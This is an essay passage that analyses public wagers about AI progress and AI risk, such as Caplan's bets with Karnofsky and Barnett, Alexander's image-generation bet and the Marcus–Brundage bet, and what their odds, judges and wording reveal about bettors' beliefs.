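Timing lowers Karnofsky's break-even probability because he can collect within three months of a clear result, while Caplan can't collect until 2044 is over. If the boom or collapse came after ten years and both men could earn 5% a year after inflation, Karnofsky would break even at a probability of about 11%.

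The value of money matters more, because a boom would make a dollar worth less to Karnofsky and a collapse would make it worth more. Suppose his income rises and falls with world output and he values each doubling of it equally. Compared with a dollar in an ordinary 2044, a dollar would then be worth about 45% as much to him after the boom and about 3.6 times as much after the collapse. Ignoring timing, he should need a credence of about 31% to accept the bet if he expects only a boom, but just 5% if he expects only a collapse. His acceptance shows that he takes extreme change seriously, but an observer can't infer a precise credence from it.

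### Milestones that proved too easy

In April 2022 a forum post gave more than a 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities. Barnett and Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated, and listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Four were high scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, including a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run of enormous size or cost, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that at most one milestone would happen by the start of 2026, or at 3-to-1 odds in their own favor that at most one would happen by 2030.

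Two people accepted. One staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and the other staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, and both paid. Barnett didn't think he had formally lost yet, but he expected to, and he thought a win would probably rest on a technicality. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well. About three years after the offer, a reader found that AI had passed all the academic tests, but the robot and the Tesla had still not met their targets.

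Barnett's explanation of his loss shows how a measure can fail to track the dispute it was meant to settle. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, a mathematics test, as very difficult. When he finally downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. The previous record of 6.9%, which had looked like proof of difficulty, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. On the programming test, an incorrect program could pass every check.

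One reader told Barnett that since he had lost so early, he should now accept the original claim that danger was three to seven years away. Barnett replied that it depended on what was being forecast. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He was right that losing a bet on exams didn't oblige him to expect a takeover by 2029. But he had written the list himself to test a claim about danger, and a reader could fairly conclude that he had underestimated how fast AI was improving.

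The odds also didn't match the claim. Several readers pointed out that someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had not said that she was 50% confident of two milestones by 2026, or 75% confident by 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu thought she should be that confident, since the milestones were much easier to achieve than the AI she feared. One critic disputed this, saying that an AI might rule every country and still be unable to wash dishes.

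A later bet about an AI crash has a similar weakness. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, a pessimist about the industry, stakes $5,000 to win $25,000. He wins if at least two of these happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. The bettors chose revenue because the companies' figures are public and a "crash" is hard to define. But if AI shares lost most of their value while customers kept paying, most people would call it a crash, and Remmelt would still lose.

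### Three correct pictures out of five

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complained that the image generator DALL-E 2 couldn't put the parts of a complicated scene together. He expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought the problem was much more fundamental, because such systems had no internal model of the world, and offered to bet.

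Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, gives the terms of a $100 bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would try five prompts on the best image generator available, making ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, showing a woman with a key-carrying raven perched on her shoulder, and another asked for a child on a llama that had a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern Branwen would decide any dispute.

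Three months later Alexander announced that he had won the bet with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not generate people, so he had used robots instead, and he accepted one as a farmer partly because it wore a hat. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to grade the pictures. Of the three pictures Alexander had counted as successes, they passed only one, a cat in a top hat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot farmer was barely in a cathedral, and its red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

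Chen's staff graded newer systems in January 2024 and passed two prompts, one short of a win. Chen acknowledges in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that even the successful cat picture depended on interpretation. The prompt, "a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", doesn't settle who is wearing the hat, and the graders decided it was the cat. According to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters had given a 90% chance that a model would win to Chen's satisfaction in 2023. They had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the models would get. Late in 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scored Google's latest system at four out of five, while Alexander gave another set of its pictures three.

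The arguments about bells and basketballs stopped once a system was clearly good enough. On the agreed date, ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right, and Alexander (2025) reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that Branwen ruled for him. Branwen accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Vitor conceded but complained, as Alexander acknowledges in *Open Thread 390* (2025), that Alexander had changed the terms slightly to suit the models and had claimed victory too early.

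Soon after making the bet, Vitor noticed another flaw, which was that counting the best of ten images makes the test much easier. A system that draws a scene correctly only one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct picture in ten. Vitor still thought it would be wrong to withdraw over this.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, accepted the verdict that Alexander had won. But he denied that five prompts could show that AI had mastered "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their systems on them. Marcus asked the same model for a stage with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times.

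Alexander answered that the model also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, which is a good reply to the worry about training. He had already admitted that it failed on harder ones. The result therefore supports his forecast that ordinary progress would fix the errors people complained about in 2022. It is also strong evidence against Vitor's view that the problem was "AI-complete", meaning that solving it required human-level intelligence. It can't settle whether the model understands what it draws, the question that interested Marcus.

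Professional betting sites have the same trouble with wording. When *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year, Polymarket and Kalshi both ruled that bets on "AI" had lost. Polymarket users alone had spent more than $6 million on that outcome, according to 404 Media's *Architects of AI Wins Time Person of the Year*.

### Unemployment in 2027

The two sides are less likely to dispute the result if the bet depends on an official statistic, provided that someone publishes it. Grilo (2025) describes such a bet in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*. If the American unemployment rate averages more than 8% over the months of 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a charity of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a charity of Grilo's choice. They will use the figures in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of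 St. Louis. At these stakes, Manheim expects to break even if he thinks the rate has a one in three chance of passing 8%. It averaged 4.0% in 2024, so it would have to more than double for him to win.

A reader asked what would happen if there were no reliable data by then. Grilo replied that the bet would follow whatever FRED reported, reliable or not, and that he and Manheim hadn't discussed what to do if it reported nothing. Three weeks later Manheim suggested that if the government halted data collection for political reasons, they could pick an arbiter or call the bet off.

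Within weeks, a federal shutdown stopped the household survey behind the statistic, and the government never published an unemployment rate for October 2025. If the same thing happened in 2027, Grilo and Manheim would have to decide whether an eleven-month average counts as the average for the year. That would matter only if the average was close to 8%, but close cases are the ones that cause disputes. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the US civilian unemployment rate (U3) for September 2026?* (2025) is more precise about which figure counts. It specifies the official series and uses the figure in FRED "when first released", so a later revision can't reopen the question.

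The bet's result will be only weak evidence about extinction. Manheim's forecast rested partly on rapid progress in AI and partly on his low opinion of American economic policy, so he could win because of an ordinary recession. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, thought there was more than a 25% chance that world energy use would jump by a quarter in a single year before 2035, but he still preferred Grilo's side. He thought robots would not be ready by 2027 and that people who lost office jobs could find other work.

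In an invented example, an observer gives a 20% chance that AI is about to transform the economy. She thinks unemployment has a 15% chance of passing 8% in 2027 if it is, and a 5% chance if it isn't. She puts the risk of extinction at 10% if the transformation is coming and 1% if not, or 2.8% overall. If Grilo wins, her estimate should fall to 2.6%. If Manheim wins, it should rise to 4.9%. Even these changes depend on her assumption that faster AI is more dangerous. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that life may look normal until extinction would learn less from either result. Grilo's earlier bet with Colbourn was about extinction itself, so it needs no assumption linking unemployment to extinction, but the only result anyone will ever see is a win for Grilo.

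### Choosing a judge

No official statistic can settle some of the most interesting claims about AI, so the bettors need a person to decide. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage published in December 2024, lists ten tasks. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three others are far harder, and require AI to write Pulitzer-caliber books and Oscar-caliber screenplays and to make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. Even if AI does the other seven tasks, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three.

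The judges can't measure whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar. They are allowed to take months and consult whomever they like. They can also count a task that no AI has attempted, if they think an AI could have done it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage agreed to choose the panel together but published the terms without naming anyone. If they leave the choice until 2028, each will know which way a strict judge is likely to rule.

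Brundage will donate $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those stakes, Brundage needs to be 91% confident of winning, while Marcus should accept if he thinks Brundage's chance is anything below that. Marcus later warned readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds, and he is right, because he should accept across that whole range. Both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. Brundage's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of 91% confidence than it would be if only the loser had to donate.

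Early in 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. In September 2026, Marcus's *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) said that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. This is one bettor's count rather than a ruling, and AI has improved quickly in mathematics, at least. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician whose criticism had led the bettors to clarify the task about proofs, has since lost a bet of his own, and by August 2026 he had conceded that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, as Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports.

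The table gives the break-even probability for whoever bet on large changes or rapid progress.

| Bet | Who decides | Break-even probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Karnofsky | Caplan | 17% | Open until the end of 2044 |
| Alexander–Vitor | Branwen, if the two disagreed | 50% | Alexander won in 2025 |
| Marcus–Brundage | A panel both men accept | 91% | Open until the end of 2027 |
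| Barnett–Besiroglu | Written criteria for each milestone | 50% for 2026, 75% for 2030 | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Grilo–Manheim | FRED's figures | 33% | Open until January 2028 |

A neutral judge is usually best, but it is easy to misjudge who is neutral. For the dishwashing robot, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to settle any dispute by emailing the paper or video's lead author and asking whether the system met the conditions. That person would know the robot better than anyone but would have an obvious reason to say yes. As a judge, Caplan has an obvious bias in the other direction, but Karnofsky knew this and accepted it before agreeing to the odds. An interested judge with a public reputation may be safer than an unnamed panel, though only for someone who already trusts that judge.

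### When to refuse and when to make a counter-offer

Advocates of betting reply that arguing over the wording is useful even if nobody ends up betting, because it shows people what they disagree about. In the exchange over Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones, for example, the person who posted the original warning said he expected AI to pass the knowledge and programming tests, but didn't think good self-driving cars or robots had to arrive before AI became dangerous. He feared a system with extremely strong software skills and an understanding of the physical world not much better than that of existing models. One commenter asked how an AI could take over without physical abilities, and whether he had in mind attacks on financial systems, computer networks and weapons. A vague argument about how soon to worry had become a specific one about whether dangerous AI needs a body. The person who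 posted the warning also withdrew it and praised the offer as a model of constructive discussion.

This benefit is limited because bettors tend to choose questions about things they can count. *Broad Timelines* points out that a "measurable and uncontroversial" event is not necessarily the best thing to forecast. *Mantic Monday*, another Astral Codex Ten post, lists whether AI will be misaligned among the questions that important disagreements depend on, and suggests that the big prediction markets may not cover the right ones.

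Many faults in wording are easy to fix, and the natural response to those is a counter-offer. If a statistic might be discontinued, the bettors can name a second source. If a word is ambiguous, they can add an example of what counts. A pessimist can also adjust the odds to allow for doubts about the judge. Suppose she thinks an event is 40% likely, but expects that if it happens, the judge will wrongly rule against her one time in four. Her chance of winning the bet is then 30%, so she should refuse to stake $35 to win $65, but she can offer to stake $25 to win $75.

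Kwa and Grilo came close to a bet in this way. Kwa turned down a version of the unemployment bet for 2029 because he had no strong view on the subject, but he listed four things he did have views on. Grilo picked energy use and offered to stake $12,000 against Kwa's $4,000, so Kwa would break even at a probability of 25%, the minimum he had given. Kwa thought the bet was favorable but still declined, because he expected financial markets to offer better odds on something so unlikely. The exchange gives no reason to think he was using the wording as an excuse, and readers can now hold him to his 25% minimum.

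A pessimist can refuse a badly worded bet outright if the result would depend mainly on something she has made no claim about. Someone who fears extinction but has no opinion on American unemployment doesn't have to bet with Grilo on it. She can also refuse if her opponent won't correct a fault she has pointed out, or insists on a judge she doesn't trust. But if she has made a claim that someone could check within a few years, it is fair to expect her to say what would settle it. Barnett told people who disliked his milestones that they were welcome to suggest better ones. If a pessimist rejects several versions of a question without ever proposing her own, observers have some reason to doubt that the wording was the problem.

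## Time, trouble and reputation

A bet with fair wording and a trusted judge still takes time to arrange and collect. Scott Sumner, who has so far chosen not to bet on anything he writes, explained his reasons on Econlib in December 2024. He had enough money and wanted to spend his last years reading novels and watching old Japanese films. Winning $50 would not change his life, and he would feel bad for a friend who lost to him. If he bet with a stranger, he knew he would pay if he lost, but he could not be sure the stranger would. If one stranger in five refuses to pay, Sumner must be about 56% confident of winning before an even-money bet is worth taking.

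Sumner thought that winning a bet could be worse than losing it. Elon Musk had implied on Twitter that the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried would escape investigation because he gave money to Democrats. Sumner thought this was plainly wrong, and imagined betting Musk and winning. Thousands of people read Sumner's old blog, many of them trolls who hated him, and he expected the trolls to bombard him with offers of further bets. They would taunt him if he refused and might not pay if he accepted and won. A reader replied that trolls currently lose nothing by talking nonsense and that betting would at least put their money at risk, though Sumner would still have to deal with the offers.

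A larger bet might be worth the effort, but Sumner's money is also his wife's, and she would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars on politics. He made an exception for a bet so favorable that she would insist on it, but said that betting markets don't offer such bets. His own forecasts suggest that they sometimes do. Before the 2024 election, he thought Donald Trump had a 50% chance of winning the popular vote, while the market odds, as he recalled them, were 25% to 30%. If those figures were right, a $1,000 bet on Trump had an expected profit of $667 to $1,000. Sumner says that setting up an account was too much hassle. He also believes that market prices are very hard to beat, so he may have trusted his 50% less than a figure closer to the market's.

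Negotiation can also use up most of what a bet is worth. Caplan's bet with Karnofsky took about a month to agree, and if Caplan wins, he will collect $1,000 in about twenty years. At a real interest rate of 5%, that is worth about $380 today. If he spent ten hours negotiating the terms, even a certain win would pay him only about $38 an hour.

Some large bets take less time to arrange. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Moll made his proposal on 14 August 2026 and the two sides agreed on the final terms the next day. In that time they agreed that a mere rebound from a recession would not qualify and that only humans would count towards output per person. All five participants can keep their money invested until the bet settles.

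Don Geddis, one of Sumner's readers, agreed with everything Sumner had written but came to almost the opposite conclusion. He recommended betting trivial sums with friends, who will pay, and treating the bragging rights as the real stake. A 2011 bet on education statistics shows how little enforcement such bets need. Caplan had forgotten the end date and thought the bet had another year to run, but the loser worked out that he had lost and announced it on Econlib.

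Small bets between acquaintances avoid most of Sumner's problems. They are less useful to a pessimist whose sincerity strangers have questioned, because those strangers would have to hear about the bet and could then send her offers of their own.

### Who looks wrong, and when

For people who write in public, reputation often matters more than the stake. In the table, a public win counts as +1, a public loss as −1, and either one as 0 if no one is alive to see the result.

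| | Extinction by the date | Survival to the date |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist's reputation | 0 | −1 |
| Optimist's reputation | 0 | +1 |

If the chance of extinction is *p*, the pessimist's expected change in reputation is −(1 − *p*) and the optimist's is 1 − *p*. At 20% these are −0.8 and +0.8, and at 90% they are −0.1 and +0.1. Someone who cares only about reputation should therefore bet on survival, whatever she believes. A prepaid bet gives the pessimist her money early, but before the event nobody can give her credit for being right.

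She can also lose by being early. If she bets on 2030 and the catastrophe comes in 2035, she will be seen as wrong for five years, while the optimist can claim another win each time a date passes. She also loses if governments listen to her and prevent the disaster. A reader of Econlib made the general point that most bets aren't conditional. Two people may disagree both about what a policy would do and about whether the government will adopt it, and a simple bet mixes the two questions.

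If humanity survives to the bet's deadline, a moderate pessimist should lose only a little credibility, but many readers will remember only that she lost. Suppose she gave a 20% chance of extinction by 2030 and her opponent gave 1%. After 2030 passes without extinction, an observer who had trusted them equally should favor the opponent by about 55% to 45%.

More careful observers don't assume that a passed deadline settles the whole dispute. The essayist Freddie deBoer, a sceptic about AI, offered to bet that it would not seriously disrupt the American economy by February 2029. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about a 60% chance of winning. But Kling did not share deBoer's scepticism, because he thought many or all of the bet's benchmarks would be breached within six or eight years.

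Refusing to bet can also hurt a person's reputation. Caplan advises readers of Bet On It to unfollow pundits who won't put money on their claims. Suppose a loss counts as −1 and a refusal as −0.5. A pessimist with a 20% credence in extinction should still refuse, because her expected result from accepting is −0.8. One with a 90% credence should accept. Someone who claims 90% but privately believes 5% should refuse, because his expected result from accepting is −0.95. The penalty for refusing therefore helps to distinguish a sincere extreme pessimist from a pretender, but not a moderate pessimist, who refuses just as the pretender does.

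Losing may be less damaging than assumed in the table. A reader of Econlib accused Caplan of "freerolling", a gambler's term for playing with nothing to lose, because he would look like a genius if he won and get credit for being brave enough to bet if he lost. Caplan gave Colbourn the same credit, calling him "brave" when announcing their 2026 bet. Another reader thought losing really would be humiliating, because people usually forget bad predictions but a public bet makes them remember.

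Optimists face this risk when they bet on what AI will be able to do, because everyone will be alive to see the result. After Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones proved too easy, one of the two bettors admitted that "my AI timelines were simply too long", according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page from the prediction site Manifold.

### Caplan's winning streak

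By January 2020 Caplan had won all 20 of his settled public bets. Sumner wrote on Econlib that the odds against this would be more than a million to one if the bets were coin tosses. But the chance of a perfect record depends heavily on how easy the bets were, and Caplan had usually taken the more sensible side. Sumner thought he himself would have won about 16 of the 20.

| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all 20 |
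|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

Sumner's estimate of 16 wins corresponds to the 80% row, which is still an impressive record. He pointed to some difficult wins, such as Caplan's 2008 prediction that petrol prices would fall sharply over the next ten years. Sumner thought Caplan might have lost that bet without the fracking boom.

Others gave more weight to how Caplan chose his bets. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a statistics blog post written when he had 23 wins, attributed his record to good judgment about "what pitches to swing at". A reader there added that Caplan had never said how many bets he turned down. A reader of Econlib (2020) thought the perfect record showed too much caution. At equal stakes, 50 wins and 10 losses would have earned twice as much as 20 wins and no losses.

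Caplan, in *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, says he starts with long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for thinkers who say "This time it's different." This is a good way to find people who exaggerate, but it is much less useful for recognising the rare occasion when they are right. Caplan accepted part of this in 2020, when he had 21 wins, writing on Econlib that his "superior sagacity" had not let him foresee the pandemic, the global shutdown or the recovery of the stock market.

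Caplan applied the same method to AI. In January 2023 he estimated that 95% or more of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. One of his readers replied in *AI Bet!* that someone who always predicts failure will be right at least that often, but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. If people call 100 inventions revolutionary and five of them are, someone who bets against them all wins 95 bets but loses the five that matter most. Because pessimists claim that AI is one of the exceptions, Caplan's wins on petrol and elections are weak evidence about whether they are right.

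### The economics exams

Caplan had given ChatGPT his labor economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. He said the result made the software only a little amazing. Matthew Barnett was surprised, since ten years earlier computers could barely produce a coherent answer to an exam question. Barnett explains in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that he challenged Caplan to a bet, knowing that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row.

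Caplan and Barnett bet $500 on whether an AI could get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. An A-minus would count, and the AI would get one attempt at each exam. Caplan would grade the exams, but Barnett could appeal to Tabarrok, who could replace an unfair exam with an earlier one. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, so Caplan could hold the money for six years.

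OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett, who had bet on the AI, had graded his own run of the exam more harshly, at 66. Caplan had expected a C that year and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that "base rates have clearly failed me."

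Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had seen the answers on his blog. To check, he gave it the midterm for a new course, and it got the highest score in the class, 74 out of 90. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he called it "the real deal". One reader complained that Caplan had taken off marks because GPT-4 didn't share his politics. Its answer about a universal basic income didn't say that the point of an experiment would be to show believers that the policy was a mistake.

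Caplan did not concede the bet, because he still saw a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. That was reasonable at the time. If an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, and its results are independent, its chance of at least five As is

6 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1 + 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.89

which leaves Caplan an 11% chance. AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so he now looks almost certain to lose. By early December 2026 he did not appear to have conceded formally, and the terms give him until 2029. His official record was therefore still perfect in March 2024, when Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024) began taking forecasts on his wagers, a year after he had admitted that his method had failed. The press had not waited for a concession, as the headline of The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) shows. It continued, "Then he tested ChatGPT."

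The outcome of the exam bet weakens one reason for dismissing the claim that AI will kill everyone. Someone who ignores warnings about AI because most new technologies disappoint has now seen that rule fail badly on AI itself. The bet did not test the claim, since neither man expects AI to kill everyone. Caplan still scoffs at the idea and may have other grounds for doing so, but he can't rely on his old 95% figure with the same confidence.

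### Yudkowsky's losses

Yudkowsky's record of betting money is worse and much shorter. In a comment on Caplan's 2017 announcement, he wrote that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both. He had bet against Trump winning the presidency and against DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, winning its match with Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Both times he had sided with superforecasters.

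He lost the AlphaGo bet because AI was better than he expected, so the loss is poor evidence that he habitually exaggerates what machines can do. He didn't give the odds for either bet, so nobody can tell whether he bet badly or was unlucky. His forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad, on which he staked no money, later turned out better than Christiano's.

These losses led him to joke about using Caplan's winning streak to save the world. He thought its survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

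An earlier wager is better evidence of what Yudkowsky believes. One commenter on the same announcement had paid him $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that does not share human goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, he can expect to profit only if he thinks the chance of this is below 1%. This bet tests his central claim more directly than a bet with a deadline, because he can't lose until such an AI exists. But he also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds one, so a person who thought superintelligence impossible could have taken his side.

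### Bets as publicity

Colbourn bet with Grilo mainly for publicity. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, he said that a smaller sum would have had less effect, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet. He would consider the bet a win if it got even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. One reader took the long comment thread as a sign that the plan was working.

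One critic of such bets cited a more extreme example. In 2023, the investor Balaji Srinivasan bet that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days, and he conceded early.

A bet can be much weaker evidence of belief when the bettor wants publicity. At a 5% real interest rate, Colbourn's bet with Grilo breaks even at a 40% chance of extinction. A campaigner who thought the chance was only 10% would expect to lose about €5,000, but he should still accept if the publicity was worth more than that to his cause. Campaign groups often spend such sums on advertising. Someone who knows about this motive can't conclude from the bet that the campaigner puts the chance of extinction at 40%. The bet is still reasonable evidence that he cares about the danger, since few people would pay €5,000 to publicise a risk they thought imaginary.

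The same problem affects bets that have nothing to do with campaigning. When Caplan won a bet on the 2016 presidential race, a reader of Econlib (2016) asked why his opponent had not used an anonymous prediction market, which offered much better odds. The reader suggested that betting with Caplan had some extra value, much as casino customers accept poor odds because they enjoy the game. Anyone who accepts poor odds for the attention or the fun will look more confident than they are.

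Critics of betting for publicity are therefore right that it makes acceptances less informative. But the people who demand public bets are partly responsible, because they ask pessimists to prove their sincerity to an audience. A pessimist who cared only about the money would look for the best terms, whether or not the bet was public.

### Objections to betting itself

Some people refuse to bet because they think gambling is wrong, though Sumner says his own distaste isn't ethical. Islam forbids gambling, and Quakers and many Methodists have long opposed it. The economist Barkley Rosser, commenting on a post by Caplan (2009), noted that some of the great world religions regard betting as evil. Rosser had no moral objection to poker, but he had never bet on the economy, politics or sport. A high-school economics teacher who read Sumner's essay was worried about gambling addiction among young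 men, now that betting apps had become part of watching sport. Someone with such a view can consistently decline even a harmless $10 bet, so as not to make gambling look respectable.

People who object to gambling may also reject bets for charity, since these are still wagers. They can instead publish probabilities for others to score, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did for the Olympiad. This is a weaker test of sincerity than a bet, because a false forecast damages only the forecaster's reputation. But a pessimist who also refuses to give any probability needs a reason other than an objection to gambling.

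Rosser's larger complaint was that a challenge to bet can be "macho posturing" that shuts down serious discussion. He had in mind Mankiw's challenge to Krugman over the Obama growth forecast. Krugman had said that the government's stimulus was too small, and could reasonably have argued that it worked even if growth fell a little short of the forecast. Other readers defended Mankiw's offer to bet as a relevant answer to Krugman, who had accused him of arguing in bad faith. One of them ranked honest debate above betting, and betting above trading accusations.

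That ranking makes sense for AI too. A bet may help a pessimist who has been called a fraud to answer the charge. But if she has published a detailed argument that advanced AI will be hard to control, challenging her to buy put options doesn't identify any mistake in it. Sumner makes a related point about economics. He doesn't think he can predict large swings in total spending, but he believes he knows how a central bank could prevent them. A safety researcher could likewise know how to make an AI system less dangerous without being good at predicting when disaster will strike.

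Cowen also thinks that betting damages discussion. After losing a bet to Caplan on American unemployment, he complained that bets lock people into positions, turn the result into a contest for status and put the winner in a "celebratory mindset". Caplan replied on Econlib that bets lock people in only by making them say clearly what they think. He thought victory laps did less harm than pundits who celebrate constantly without ever specifying what would count as winning. Some readers thought he had been gloating, and one argued that a bet makes it even harder for people to abandon a public position. Caplan's own behaviour over the exams is a counterexample. He had bet $500 against AI, and within three months he published GPT-4's answers in full and wrote that he had been wrong.
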